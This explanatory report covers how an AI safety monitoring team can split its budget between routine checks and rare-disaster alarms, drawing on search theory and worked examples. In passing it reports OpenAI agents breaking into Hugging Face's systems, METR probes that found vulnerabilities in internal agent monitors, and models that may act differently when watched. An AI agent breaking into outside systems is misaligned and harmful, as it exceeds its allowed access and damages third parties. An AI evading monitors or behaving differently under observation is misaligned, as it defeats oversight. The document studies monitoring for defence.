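# Dividing an AI safety monitoring budget between routine checks and alarms for rare disasters

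## What is being divided, and what does each share buy?

AI safety monitoring means watching AI systems, before and after release, for behaviour that could cause harm. Developers, independent evaluators and government bodies all do it. A monitoring team with a fixed annual budget can divide it between routine checks and rare-event alarms. Routine checks are cheap tests or reviews that the team repeats often, on a schedule or on a sample of activity. Rare-event alarms are automatic detectors, deep investigations or targeted searches aimed at an improbable event that would cause very large losses. Time a reviewer spends on one is not available for the other, so the team has to decide how much of the budget each should get.

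### The budget

The budget covers staff, computing power and time as well as money. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists what an evaluation team needs. This includes compute for long test runs and re-runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find the software bugs and model refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is. The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. If a developer holds back a release until the tests finish, those four weeks delay the release.

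Reviewers' attention is a separate limit. An automatic detector can flag thousands of cases overnight, but people have to read them, and a team's review capacity is the number it can examine properly in a given time. Outside experts are scarcer still. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but concede that few organisations are qualified to do this and that those few may have to pull staff away from research and from testing models before release. A deep investigation can therefore leave some routine tests undone.

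These resources are hard to convert into one another. A developer with spare chips, for example, cannot quickly exchange them for experienced reviewers. Calculations for dividing a budget still need a common unit, but using one hides this difficulty.

### Four ways to spend it

One routine check is a standing evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests that the team runs on every new model version. A run can be very cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates compute costs, excluding staff time, at April 2025 prices. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost $0.57 to run on the open model Llama-3.2-90B and $81.27 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GAIA Level 3, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, cost $9.37 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and $1,265.02 on GPT-4.5. Each test therefore cost well over a hundred times as much on one model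 as on the other. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the dollar figures are out of date, but the wide gap in cost between models is more likely to persist.

A sampled review of agent logs has the opposite cost profile, because nearly all of the money goes to staff. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks largely on its own, for instance by writing and running code, and its log is the record of what it did. Reviewers might read 200 randomly chosen sessions each week.

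The other share of the budget goes to searching for one-in-a-million failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every million requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of finding a case, yet a service that handles a billion requests will produce about a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. They estimate the probability that each test query triggers the bad behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead have the model begin many answers and repeatedly shift sampling toward the beginnings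 that look more likely to end in failure.

The last example is an investigation by outside experts. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, this time with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

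This kind of work is hard to price in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the same two groups then planned two days on site at OpenAI and stayed six. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted analysis alone at roughly $400,000. At the 2025 prices above, that would have paid for more than 300 runs of GAIA Level 3 on GPT-4.5, or over 40,000 on DeepSeek-R1.

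### The vocabulary

The table below defines the terms needed to compare such different purchases. Its examples for base rate, sensitivity, false alarm rate and precision all use one invented log of 10,000 agent actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The yearly probability or frequency of an event multiplied by the loss it causes | Four outages a year at $5,000 each: $20,000 a year |
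| Detection curve | The probability of detecting a hazard as a function of what a team spends on looking for it | Ten hours of search find a certain flaw 30% of the time, twenty hours 50% |
| Base rate | The share of all monitored actions or cases that are in fact harmful | 10 actions in 10,000: 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | The share of harmful cases that a detector flags | The detector flags 8 of the 10: 80% |
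| False alarm rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector flags | It also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions: about 1% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful | 8 of the 108 flags: about 7% |
| Detection lag | The time between the start of a harmful event, or the crossing of a danger threshold, and its discovery | An agent starts copying passwords on Monday and a reviewer notices on Friday: four days |

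This detector catches most of the harm and rarely flags a harmless action, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one.

Detection lag deserves a closer look, since it ties money to danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place an AI system's capabilities on a single scale of danger and work out how likely a set of tests is to reveal that the system has crossed a threshold. If the tests are equally strong all along the stretch above the threshold, the probability is

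1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far past the threshold the system already is, and k is the strength of the tests, a rate of detection per unit of danger. With k = 0.5, a system one unit past the line has a 39% chance of discovery, and a system four units past it has an 86% chance. Weak tests will probably catch it in the end. By then it is a more dangerous system.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators with limited budgets. In these simulations, a task that takes a person twice as long also costs about twice as much to run, so an evaluator who is short of funds drops the hardest tasks first. An evaluator who tracks danger with a weighted test score then discovers it late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely the evaluator is to miss it entirely before the simulated period ends in 2030. A different estimator, which fits a curve of success rates against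 task difficulty, performs well even on a much smaller budget. Part of the lag therefore comes from how the evaluator interprets the results, and can be reduced without a larger budget. Bova defines the lag as the median delay among runs in which the danger is discovered, so it understates how poorly an evaluator performs when it often misses the danger.

### What a check buys

A check can buy three things. It can stop a harm, it can show how often harms occur, and it can deter them.

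Monitoring can stop a harm only if it detects the harm before it is finished. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. Discovery that late can limit the aftermath but cannot prevent the break-in. Charnock and colleagues point out that much monitoring of agents runs after the fact, so other fast-moving harms could also be finished before anyone detects them. Searching for flaws before release has an advantage here, because the developer can fix them before any user encounters them.

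Estimating how often a harm occurs is a separate use of the budget from searching for failures, because a successful search may not reveal the rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that finding an input that makes a model fail does not by itself establish how often the model fails in ordinary use. A random sample of logs gives a reliable rate for common failures but usually no information about very rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. These rates matter for dividing the budget because a team cannot compute its expected losses without them.

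Deterrence works only on those who know about the checks and can change their behaviour, such as an employee, a customer who wants help with a weapon, a developer expecting an inspector, or perhaps an AI model that can tell when people are watching. It has no effect on a software bug. Deterrence is easy to undervalue because a check that deters everyone finds nothing, so it looks like a waste of money from the outside.

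### What others have worked out

Little work addresses this division directly. The closest is a 2024 model by Bova and colleagues of an evaluator building up a set of tests over time. They conclude that the evaluator should balance tests for more severe dangers with tests close to the current estimated frontier of capability, because this mix gives steady progress in tracking AI systems and limits how far the tracking lags behind. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't give a ratio for dividing a budget. The model leaves out the harm each capability could cause, so it can't be used to compare expected losses.

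The forum post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues for concentrating safety spending on a small share of an AI system's actions. If extra-safe treatment costs 100 times as much but applies to only 0.1% of actions, the total cost rises by about 10%. The post is about using safer, more expensive agents for the riskiest tasks, not about detection, and its author accepts that the argument fails if risk is spread across many tasks.

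*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) covers another split, between detection and prevention. It contains a proof that, against a sufficiently capable attacker, the best amount to spend on detection is zero. In that model, detection itself adds to the most extreme losses, which may not be true of AI monitoring in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that money for detection is always well spent.

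An answer therefore draws on several fields. Search theory deals with how to spread limited effort over places where something may be hidden. The study of inspection deals with people who know they may be inspected. Statistics covers what a run of clean results can prove, and decision theory covers choices made when the probabilities are uncertain. Research on AI evaluation and monitoring supplies the measurements.

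How large the whole safety budget should be is a separate and better-known question, and a team can accept any answer to it and still divide the budget badly. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both and studies whether extra safety compute should come from reducing service to customers or from slowing research into stronger models.

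Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when it is useful to talk of increasing a "safety budget". Such talk usually assumes that developers choose measures by the safety gained relative to the cost, which they do not necessarily do. The same assumption may fail when dividing a budget. Where law or habit dictates what a team must test, the team can choose only how to spend the remainder.

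### An invented company

Consider an invented AI company, whose figures will serve for the calculations from here on. It faces two hazards.

- **Routine failures** happen 100 times a year and cost $10,000 each, an expected loss of $1 million a year.
- **A disaster** has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year.

The company's monitoring team has a budget of 100 units to divide between routine checks for the first kind of failure and a rare-event alarm for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a failure caught in time causes no loss and that checks have no deterrent effect.

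The disaster carries ten times the expected loss of all the routine failures combined, but over ten years the team can expect to see about 1,000 routine failures and has a roughly 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. The difference in expected loss doesn't mean the team should spend ten times as much on disaster alarms. The value of an extra unit of budget is the probability of detection it adds multiplied by the expected loss at stake, and the figures so far don't show how the probability of detection changes with spending for either kind of failure.

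## How should the budget be split when each extra unit buys less?

To compare what an extra unit of budget is worth on two hazards, a team needs a detection curve for each. The easiest curves to work with show diminishing returns, where each unit adds less than the one before. For these curves, the best split has an exact solution.

### The value of the last unit

Let Vᵢ be the expected loss from hazard i, xᵢ the spending on it, and pᵢ(xᵢ) the probability of detecting it at that level of spending. If detection prevents the loss, the team wants to make the total

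V₁p₁(x₁) + V₂p₂(x₂) + … + Vₙpₙ(xₙ)

as large as it can, while the x's add up to no more than the budget.

Suppose that the last unit spent on reading agent logs averts $10,000 of expected loss a year, and that one more unit spent on attacking the company's own monitoring system would avert $30,000. Moving a unit from the logs to the attacks gains $20,000. The team can repeat the move, but the gain shrinks each time, because the attacks turn up less and the log reviewers give up more valuable hours. It should stop when the last unit averts the same expected loss in both places. In symbols,

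Vᵢpᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

for every hazard that receives any money. Here pᵢ′ is the slope of the detection curve, and λ is the expected loss that the last unit averts. If even the first unit on a hazard would avert less than λ, the team should spend nothing on that hazard.

The equality applies only to the last unit spent on each hazard, so a team can satisfy it exactly and still spend twenty times as much on one hazard as on another.

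The total also depends on the assumption that money spent looking for one hazard does nothing to detect the others. If a log review turns up both ordinary bugs and early signs of a disaster, that assumption is false, and the team would have to count both as benefits of the review.

### Koopman's search for submarines

The best-known solution comes from the Second World War, when the US Navy had to decide where to send a limited number of planes and ships to look for enemy submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the Navy's studies in a confidential 1946 report and later published much of the same material openly in *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957). *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) still used his two-region model as the natural starting point for the subject.

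Philip Morse explained why returns diminish by describing a person looking for a book on badly ordered shelves. If each glance has a small probability g of landing on the right book, the chance of finding it in n glances is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−ng). Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, put the speed of such a search at 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a person searching 600 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one within four minutes and an 86% chance within eight. The second four minutes add only 23 percentage points because many of the glances fall on books the person has already seen.

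A perfectly orderly search, with no repeats, would certainly find the book within four minutes. Morse recommended orderly searching wherever possible, but warned that small random departures from a planned flight path bring the odds back down to the exponential curve. Engler called the random-search assumption conservative but realistic for much the same reason.

For a monitoring team, the exponential detection curve is

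pᵢ(xᵢ) = 1 − e^(−xᵢ/sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the amount of spending that gives a 63% chance of detection. A large sᵢ means that the hazard is hard to find. The next unit spent on hazard i then averts (Vᵢ/sᵢ)e^(−xᵢ/sᵢ), and setting this equal to λ gives

xᵢ = sᵢ ln(Vᵢ/(sᵢλ)) if Vᵢ/sᵢ is greater than λ, and xᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The team adjusts λ until the spending adds up to the budget. In Koopman's problem, sᵢ corresponds to the size of a region of sea and Vᵢ to the probability that the submarine is in it. The submarine could be in only one place, whereas an AI developer may face several hazards in the same year. The formula is the same because only the total matters. Iida (1984) is closer to the developer's problem because it gives the searcher a separate reward for finding the target in each place.

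This solution can assign no effort to the region most likely to contain the target. In one of Morse's examples, the target has a 40% chance of being in a small region that makes up a fifth of the search area, and a 60% chance of being in the rest. A searcher with enough effort to cover only a quarter of the whole area should spend all of it in the small region. With enough effort to cover half the area, the searcher should spend 47% of it there. (These figures are for regular sweeps, which do somewhat better than random ones.) Similarly, the hazard with the largest expected loss may deserve no money if a little searching would hardly change the chance of finding it.

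Ignoring the rule moderately increases the effort needed in Morse's examples. In one with three regions, a searcher who spread effort evenly would need about 20% more to reach the same probability of success.

A team can also reach the best split without solving for λ, by assigning each unit of budget in turn to the hazard where it gains the most. Engler notes Koopman's earlier finding that if a search fails and the searcher then receives more resources, the best way to add them gives the same totals as planning with the full amount from the start. A team whose budget grows during the year can therefore build on what it has already spent and still reach the best split.

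### The invented company's best split

The invented company's expected annual losses are $1 million from routine failures and $10 million from the possible disaster. Suppose x units of routine checks catch a fraction 1 − e^(−x/20) of routine failures, and x units spent on the alarm give a 1 − e^(−x/100) chance of catching the disaster. Twenty units of routine checks would then catch 63% of routine failures, while a 63% chance of catching the disaster would take the whole budget of 100 units.

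At the start, routine checks avert $1 million ÷ 20 = $50,000 of losses per unit spent, and the alarm averts $10 million ÷ 100 = $100,000, so the first money should go to the alarm. As spending on the alarm, x, rises, the value of a further unit there falls. It reaches $50,000 when e^(−x/100) = ½, or x = 100 × ln 2, which is about 69.3 units. A company with a smaller budget than that should spend it all on the alarm.

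This company has 30.7 units left. To keep the value of another unit equal in both places, x₁/20 and x₂/100 must rise by equal amounts, so the alarm gets five units for every one that goes to routine checks. Routine checks therefore receive a sixth of the remainder, about 5.1 units, and the alarm ends up with 94.9. At that point, another unit would avert about $38,700 in either place.

| Units on routine checks | Units on the alarm | Routine losses averted ($ thousand a year) | Disaster losses averted ($ thousand a year) | Total |
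|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 6,321 | 6,321 |
| 5.1 | 94.9 | 226 | 6,128 | 6,354 |
| 20 | 80 | 632 | 5,507 | 6,139 |
| 50 | 50 | 918 | 3,935 | 4,853 |
| 100 | 0 | 993 | 0 | 993 |

The best split averts about $6.35 million in losses a year, compared with about $4.85 million for the even split. But the best split misses 77 of the 100 routine failures each year, which might be hard to explain to customers. Judging by the table, raising routine checks to 20 units would be a cheap compromise. It would catch 63 of the 100 failures and reduce total averted losses by about $215,000 a year, or 3%.

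The best split is lopsided mainly because the disaster would cost so much. Neither detection curve has increasing returns at any point, so they cannot be the reason. If the disaster cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, the two hazards would have equal expected losses, and the best split would be about 43 units for routine checks and 57 for the alarm. The alarm would still get more because its returns diminish more slowly. At $1 billion, the alarm gets 95 units.

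### Checks at regular intervals

Some faults, such as a content filter that stopped working after a software update, keep doing damage until someone finds them. For these faults, the team has to choose how often to check, which requires a different calculation.

Suppose faults of kind i start at random times, and each causes losses at a steady rate until the next check finds it. The expected loss rate, Lᵢ, is the number of these faults that start in a year multiplied by the loss one would cause if it ran for a full year. With fᵢ evenly spaced checks a year, the average fault runs for half the gap between checks, or 1/(2fᵢ) of a year, so the expected yearly loss is Lᵢ/(2fᵢ).

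One more check a year reduces this loss by about Lᵢ/(2fᵢ²) and costs cᵢ. At the best schedule, the last dollar spent on each kind of check averts the same loss, so Lᵢ/(2fᵢ²cᵢ) = λ. Solving for the frequency gives

fᵢ = √(Lᵢ/(2λcᵢ))

which makes the frequency proportional to the square root of the expected loss rate divided by the cost per check. A hazard 100 times as serious deserves checks only 10 times as often, if the checks cost the same.

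For example, a team might have the budget for 110 checks a year and face two faults, one minor and one serious, that each start about once a year. The minor fault costs $1,000 a day until found, and the serious one costs $100,000 a day. The square-root rule gives 10 checks to the minor fault and 100 to the serious one. The minor fault then lasts 18 days on average and the serious one just under 2, for a total loss of about $201,000 a year. Checking for each fault 55 times a year raises the loss to about $335,000. Dividing the checks in exact proportion to seriousness gives about 108.9 to the serious fault and 1.1 to the minor one. The loss is again about $335,000, because the minor fault now lasts for months.

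The square-root rule gives every hazard some checks, unlike the solution for exponential detection curves, which can give a hazard none. This is because the formula assumes that an unchecked fault keeps causing losses forever, so the first check is always worth making. The formula doesn't suit a harm that finishes in an afternoon or one that gets worse as it goes on. If the loss grows with the square of the time undetected, the same steps lead to a cube root, and a hazard 100 times as serious warrants checks only 4.6 times as often.

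### Screening without a memory

The square root appears again in a well-known result about airport security. Suppose one wrongdoer is hiding in a population of N people, and the authorities know the probability pᵢ that it is person i. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that inspecting people in proportion to these probabilities can be no better than picking them at random, even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate.

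The result applies to a checkpoint that keeps no record of whom it has already inspected. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out the derivation clearly. Let qᵢ be the probability that any given inspection falls on person i. If person i is the wrongdoer, the authorities need 1/qᵢ inspections on average to reach them. Averaging over everyone it might be, the expected number of inspections is

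p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N.

With uniform sampling, every qᵢ is 1/N, and the sum is N because the p's add up to 1. With sampling in proportion to risk, qᵢ = pᵢ, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Press explains that screeners who follow the risk scores waste effort inspecting the same innocent high-risk people repeatedly. The smallest possible sum is (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)², which the authorities reach only by making qᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. The algebra is the same as for regular checks, which is why checking evenly and checking in proportion to seriousness produced the same loss in the example above.

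An AI company might face this problem when reviewing customer accounts. Suppose one of 1,010 accounts belongs to someone who wants help with a weapon. Ten accounts look risky, and each has a 5% chance of being that account. Each of the other 1,000 has a 0.05% chance. Reviewers need 1,010 checks on average to find the account, whether they sample uniformly or in proportion to risk. Under the square-root rule, they check each risky account ten times as often as each ordinary one and need 605 checks on average.

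The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the population contains exactly one wrongdoer, who does not react to the odds of inspection, that the probabilities are correct and stay the same, and that an inspection always recognises the wrongdoer and never accuses anyone else. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that if an inspection recognises person i only with probability rᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ/rᵢ), so among people with the same pᵢ, those who are harder to recognise should be inspected more often.

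The best strategy changes if reviewers keep a record of past inspections. Reviewers who can rank the accounts by risk should start with the riskiest and never check one twice, which takes 258 checks on average in this example. Picking accounts at random but skipping those already cleared takes about 506, which is still fewer than the best possible weighting takes without a record. Most companies can keep such a record, so Press's result matters to them mainly when the record stops being useful, for instance because banned users return under new names or because an account that was harmless last month has since changed hands.

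If reviewers record which accounts they have inspected but an inspection can miss the wrongdoer, they should inspect some accounts more than once. After mᵢ clean inspections of account i, the chance that the next one finds the wrongdoer is proportional to pᵢ(1 − rᵢ)^mᵢ rᵢ, and the reviewers should next inspect the account where this is largest. Each clean result lowers the value of inspecting the same account again, so this search also has diminishing returns.

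The best split also depends on whether there is a deadline. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's objection that when the number of inspections is limited, the wrongdoer may escape, so the average time to discovery is the wrong thing to minimise. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) minimises the probability of escape instead. In the example of the 1,010 accounts, with only 40 checks and still no record of which accounts have been checked, the square-root rule finds the wrongdoer 17% of the time. Spending all 40 checks on the ten risky accounts raises that to 49%. A fixed testing period before a release is closer to Meng's problem, while a log review that continues for years is closer to Press's.

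### The unknown detection curve

The invented company could calculate its best split only because we gave it two detection curves. In the table below, we change only how hard the disaster is to detect.

| Chance of detecting the disaster if the alarm receives all 100 units | Best spending on the alarm | Expected loss averted a year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 99.9% | 35 units | $10.95 million |
| 99% | 73 units | $10.48 million |
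| 63% | 95 units | $6.35 million |
| 18% | 79 units | $2.11 million |
| 1% | 22 units | $1.00 million |
| 0.3% | 0 units | $0.99 million |

The best amount to spend on the alarm first rises and then falls as detection gets harder, because a disaster that is easy to detect needs little spending, while spending on an almost undetectable one prevents little loss. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million a year in every row, so a team that knows only that figure cannot tell whether to spend 95 units on the alarm or none. If the company assumes the 63% curve and spends 95 units on the alarm when the 1% curve is the true one, it averts about $320,000 in losses a year instead of $1 million.

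The curve may not be exponential either. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that the exponential assumption is fairly realistic for many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere, and gave a method for solving the problem without it. Repeated tests of an AI model could well depart from the exponential, because the runs resemble one another. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how much repeated runs reveal about which step of a long chain of AI reasoning went wrong. If the outcomes of the runs have a correlation of ρ, they never give more information than 1/ρ independent runs would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs give less information than ten independent ones. If safety tests are correlated in the same way, the team would reach the flat part of the curve much sooner than the number of tests suggests.

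Morse could take detection curves as given because the Navy could measure them by flying past a target at known distances and counting how often the observers saw it. He warned that searchers who overestimate their equipment will think they have covered an area and stop too early. AI developers rarely have such measurements. For example, METR found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring, but that result alone isn't enough to predict what a fourth week would have found.

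A team could estimate how quickly the returns on review time diminish by planting known flaws in a system and recording how many the reviewers find after ten hours, twenty hours and so on. This should work reasonably well for routine failures, since the team has plenty of real ones to copy. For a disaster that has never happened, someone has to invent the flaws, and a flaw that a colleague could think of is probably easier to find than a real one.

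## When does it pay to concentrate on rare disasters?

There are three arguments for spending nearly all of a monitoring budget on rare disasters, and people often treat them as one. The first is that losses have a heavy tail, so a few very large events account for much of the expected loss. The second is that detection has increasing returns, so a small effort achieves almost nothing. The third compares an alarm to a financial option, which costs little and occasionally pays a lot. Each argument needs different evidence, and the second and third can lead to opposite advice.

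### How much of the loss lies in the tail

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. It has two parameters: the smallest loss it covers, x_min, and an exponent a, which is lower when the tail is heavier. The fraction of events that cause a loss greater than u is

(u/x_min)^(−a)

and, as long as a is greater than 1, those events carry a share of the expected loss equal to

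(u/x_min)^(1 − a).

Suppose the smallest incident costs $10,000. If a = 1.2, about 1 incident in 4,000 costs more than 1,000 times that, or $10 million, yet these incidents account for about 25% of the expected loss. If a = 2, only one in a million costs that much, and together they account for 0.1% of the expected loss.

The physicist Mark Newman derives both formulas in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and estimates exponents for a dozen sets of real data. His exponent equals a + 1, so his estimates put a at about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 2.0 for the sizes of earthquakes and 0.8 for the intensity of wars. (The expected loss is infinite when a is 1 or less.) Heavy tails are therefore common, but the share of the total that comes from the largest events varies enormously.

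Newman also warns that models other than a power law may fit very uneven data. The sizes of forest fires, for example, could follow a power law up to a point and then fall off. If a = 1.2 but no incident can cost more than 10,000 times the minimum, the share of the total cost that comes from incidents over 1,000 times the minimum drops from 25% to 11%. A company's losses are limited because it cannot lose more than it has, but the public's losses can keep growing after the company is bankrupt. A regulator may therefore have good reason to worry more about the tail than the company does.

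It isn't clear what exponent would suit AI incidents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale for grading the harm done by AI agents. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live customer-facing database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. These harms clearly vary widely, but the grades only rank them. A 10 isn't any fixed number of times worse than a 7, so nobody could estimate the exponent from the grades.

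The table below shows how the exponent, if known, would affect the invented company's budget. It assumes that routine checks catch incidents up to 1,000 times the minimum and the alarm catches larger ones. It uses the earlier detection curves, which have diminishing returns and give a 63% chance of detection for 20 units spent on routine checks or 100 units spent on the alarm.

| Exponent a | Incidents over 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of expected loss | Best spending on the alarm, out of 100 units |
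|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% | 38 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 57 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 1,400 | 71% | 71 |

A heavier tail rightly moves money to the alarm, but only gradually. Even when rare incidents carry 71% of the expected loss, routine checks still get 29 units. The split doesn't go to an extreme because the tail changes only the expected loss at stake, not how quickly the returns on each kind of detection diminish.

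Even with diminishing returns, spending the whole budget on one hazard can be right if the last unit spent there is still worth more than the first unit spent anywhere else. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018) applies the same test to dividing attention. At the invented company, spending everything on alarms would pass this test only if rare incidents accounted for at least 93% of the expected loss, which means an exponent of about 1.01. A heavy tail can therefore justify a large alarm budget, but it justifies spending everything on alarms only if it is heavier than almost any tail with a finite average on Newman's list.

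The forum post *fat tails discourage compromise* makes a different argument from heavy tails, about choosing between options scored on two qualities. If both scores have thin tails, the option with the highest total is usually fairly good at both. If both have heavy tails, it usually has one enormous score and one ordinary one. This could be a reason for a team to buy a specialised monitoring tool instead of one that is passable at catching both bugs and disasters. However, according to one commenter, the argument applies only when value is roughly linear in the two qualities, and the benefits of monitoring are not linear when returns diminish. The argument also concerns which tools to pick, not how to divide the budget, since a team can split its money evenly between two specialised tools.

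### An alarm that needs 80 units to start

Increasing returns make a much stronger case for all-or-nothing spending. Suppose the company's alarm has a fixed cost of 80 units, perhaps to hire specialists, give them access and build their tools. Up to that point it detects nothing. If x is greater than 80, the chance of detecting the disaster is

1 − e^(−(x − 80)/40).

Routine checks work as before, with $1 million a year at stake. The next table shows the total loss averted each year, in thousands of dollars, for three expected losses from the disaster.

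| Units on the alarm | Disaster's expected loss $2 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 993 | 993 | 993 |
| 50 | 918 | 918 | 918 |
| 80 | 632 | 632 | 632 |
| 90 | 836 | 946 | 2,605 |
| 96 | 841 | 1,005 | 3,478 |
| 100 | 787 | 984 | 3,935 |

If the expected loss is $2 million, the company should spend nothing on the alarm. Once the expected loss passes about $2.5 million, the best amount to spend jumps to about 96 units. Above about $3.3 million, the alarm should get the whole budget.

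An even split is worse than spending nothing on the alarm in every column of the table, because the 50 units pay for an alarm that doesn't work and the routine checks lose half their funding. Half-funding the alarm is therefore never the right choice, even as a compromise for a manager who is unsure whether to fund it. Spending 80 units on the alarm is the worst choice in the table.

The rule from the previous section, that the last unit should avert the same loss on every hazard, doesn't help here. A team that assigns each unit in turn to wherever it averts the most loss will never start the alarm, because the first unit spent on it averts none. With $10 million at stake, the team would avert $993,000 a year instead of $3.9 million. To find the best split, it has to compare the best plan that includes the alarm with the best plan that doesn't.

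A team facing a large fixed cost also needs to know its full budget at the start of the year. With diminishing returns, a team can add to what it has already spent and still reach the best split, and *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) states the general theorem. With other curves this is not always possible, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) points to a counterexample in a 1975 book by Stone. The invented company is another. With $10 million at stake, it should put everything into routine checks if it has 80 units to spend, but everything into the alarm if it has 100. If it spends 80 units on routine checks and then gets 20 more in the summer, it can no longer afford the alarm, and the best it can do is buy more routine checks.

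### Where increasing returns come from

Increasing returns can come from a fixed cost, but they also appear when several things must all go right. The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside use this idea to explain why a small part of research has most of the impact. A researcher needs time, computing power, good collaborators and good judgement, and if one of these is close to zero, more of the others makes little difference.

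An alarm works in much the same way. A detector has to flag the event, a reviewer has to recognise it, and someone has to act in time. Suppose each of these three stages succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/20) when it gets x units of budget, and the team splits the budget equally among them. The first 30 units give the chain a 6% chance of success, the next 30 add 19 percentage points, and the 30 after that add 22. The chain has increasing returns at first even though each stage has diminishing returns.

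Human reviewers may also have increasing returns on their time. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) studies an operator who watches camera feeds and has to decide quickly whether each one shows something important. It uses models from cognitive psychology in which the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until a critical time, then rising steeply, then flattening out. The paper proves that if the cases are identical and the total time is fixed, the operator should divide the time equally among some of them and drop the rest. If f(t) is the chance of being right after t minutes on a case, and T is the total time, the number of cases to keep is the m that maximizes m × f(T/m).

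For example, suppose a reviewer has an hour for 20 flagged cases, and the chance of a correct decision after t minutes on a case is f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)). Spending three minutes on each case produces 2.4 correct decisions on average. Splitting the hour equally among nine cases and ignoring the other eleven produces 7.6. If each extra minute on a case helped less than the one before, equal time for every case would be best. The curve for reading a long agent log may have a different shape from the curve for glancing at a camera feed, and dropping cases is much easier to accept when a miss does little harm. But the calculation suggests that a quick look at everything can be a poor use of reviewers' time.

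A half-funded alarm can also be worthless because it doesn't change what anyone does. If a decision-maker clearly prefers one action, evidence that shifts their beliefs only slightly won't change their choice, so it has no value. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces this observation to a 1984 paper by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz.

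Suppose the invented company believes there is a 1% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause the $1 billion disaster. Delaying the release to fix it would cost $50 million, so the company should delay only if the chance is above 5%. A weak test catches 30% of flawed models and also flags 10% of sound ones. If it flags this model, the chance of a flaw rises to only 2.9%, so the company should still release the model and should not pay anything for the test. A stronger test catches 80% of flawed models and flags 1% of sound ones. A flag now raises the chance to 45%, so the company should delay, and the test is worth about $7.1 million before subtracting its cost.

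Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average. He shows that if the decision-maker gets information in its most useful form, its value does have diminishing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. The proof mixes a full test with no test. If a team has the budget for half the information, it can run the full test half the time, chosen at random, and get half the benefit. When he assumes instead that the information comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

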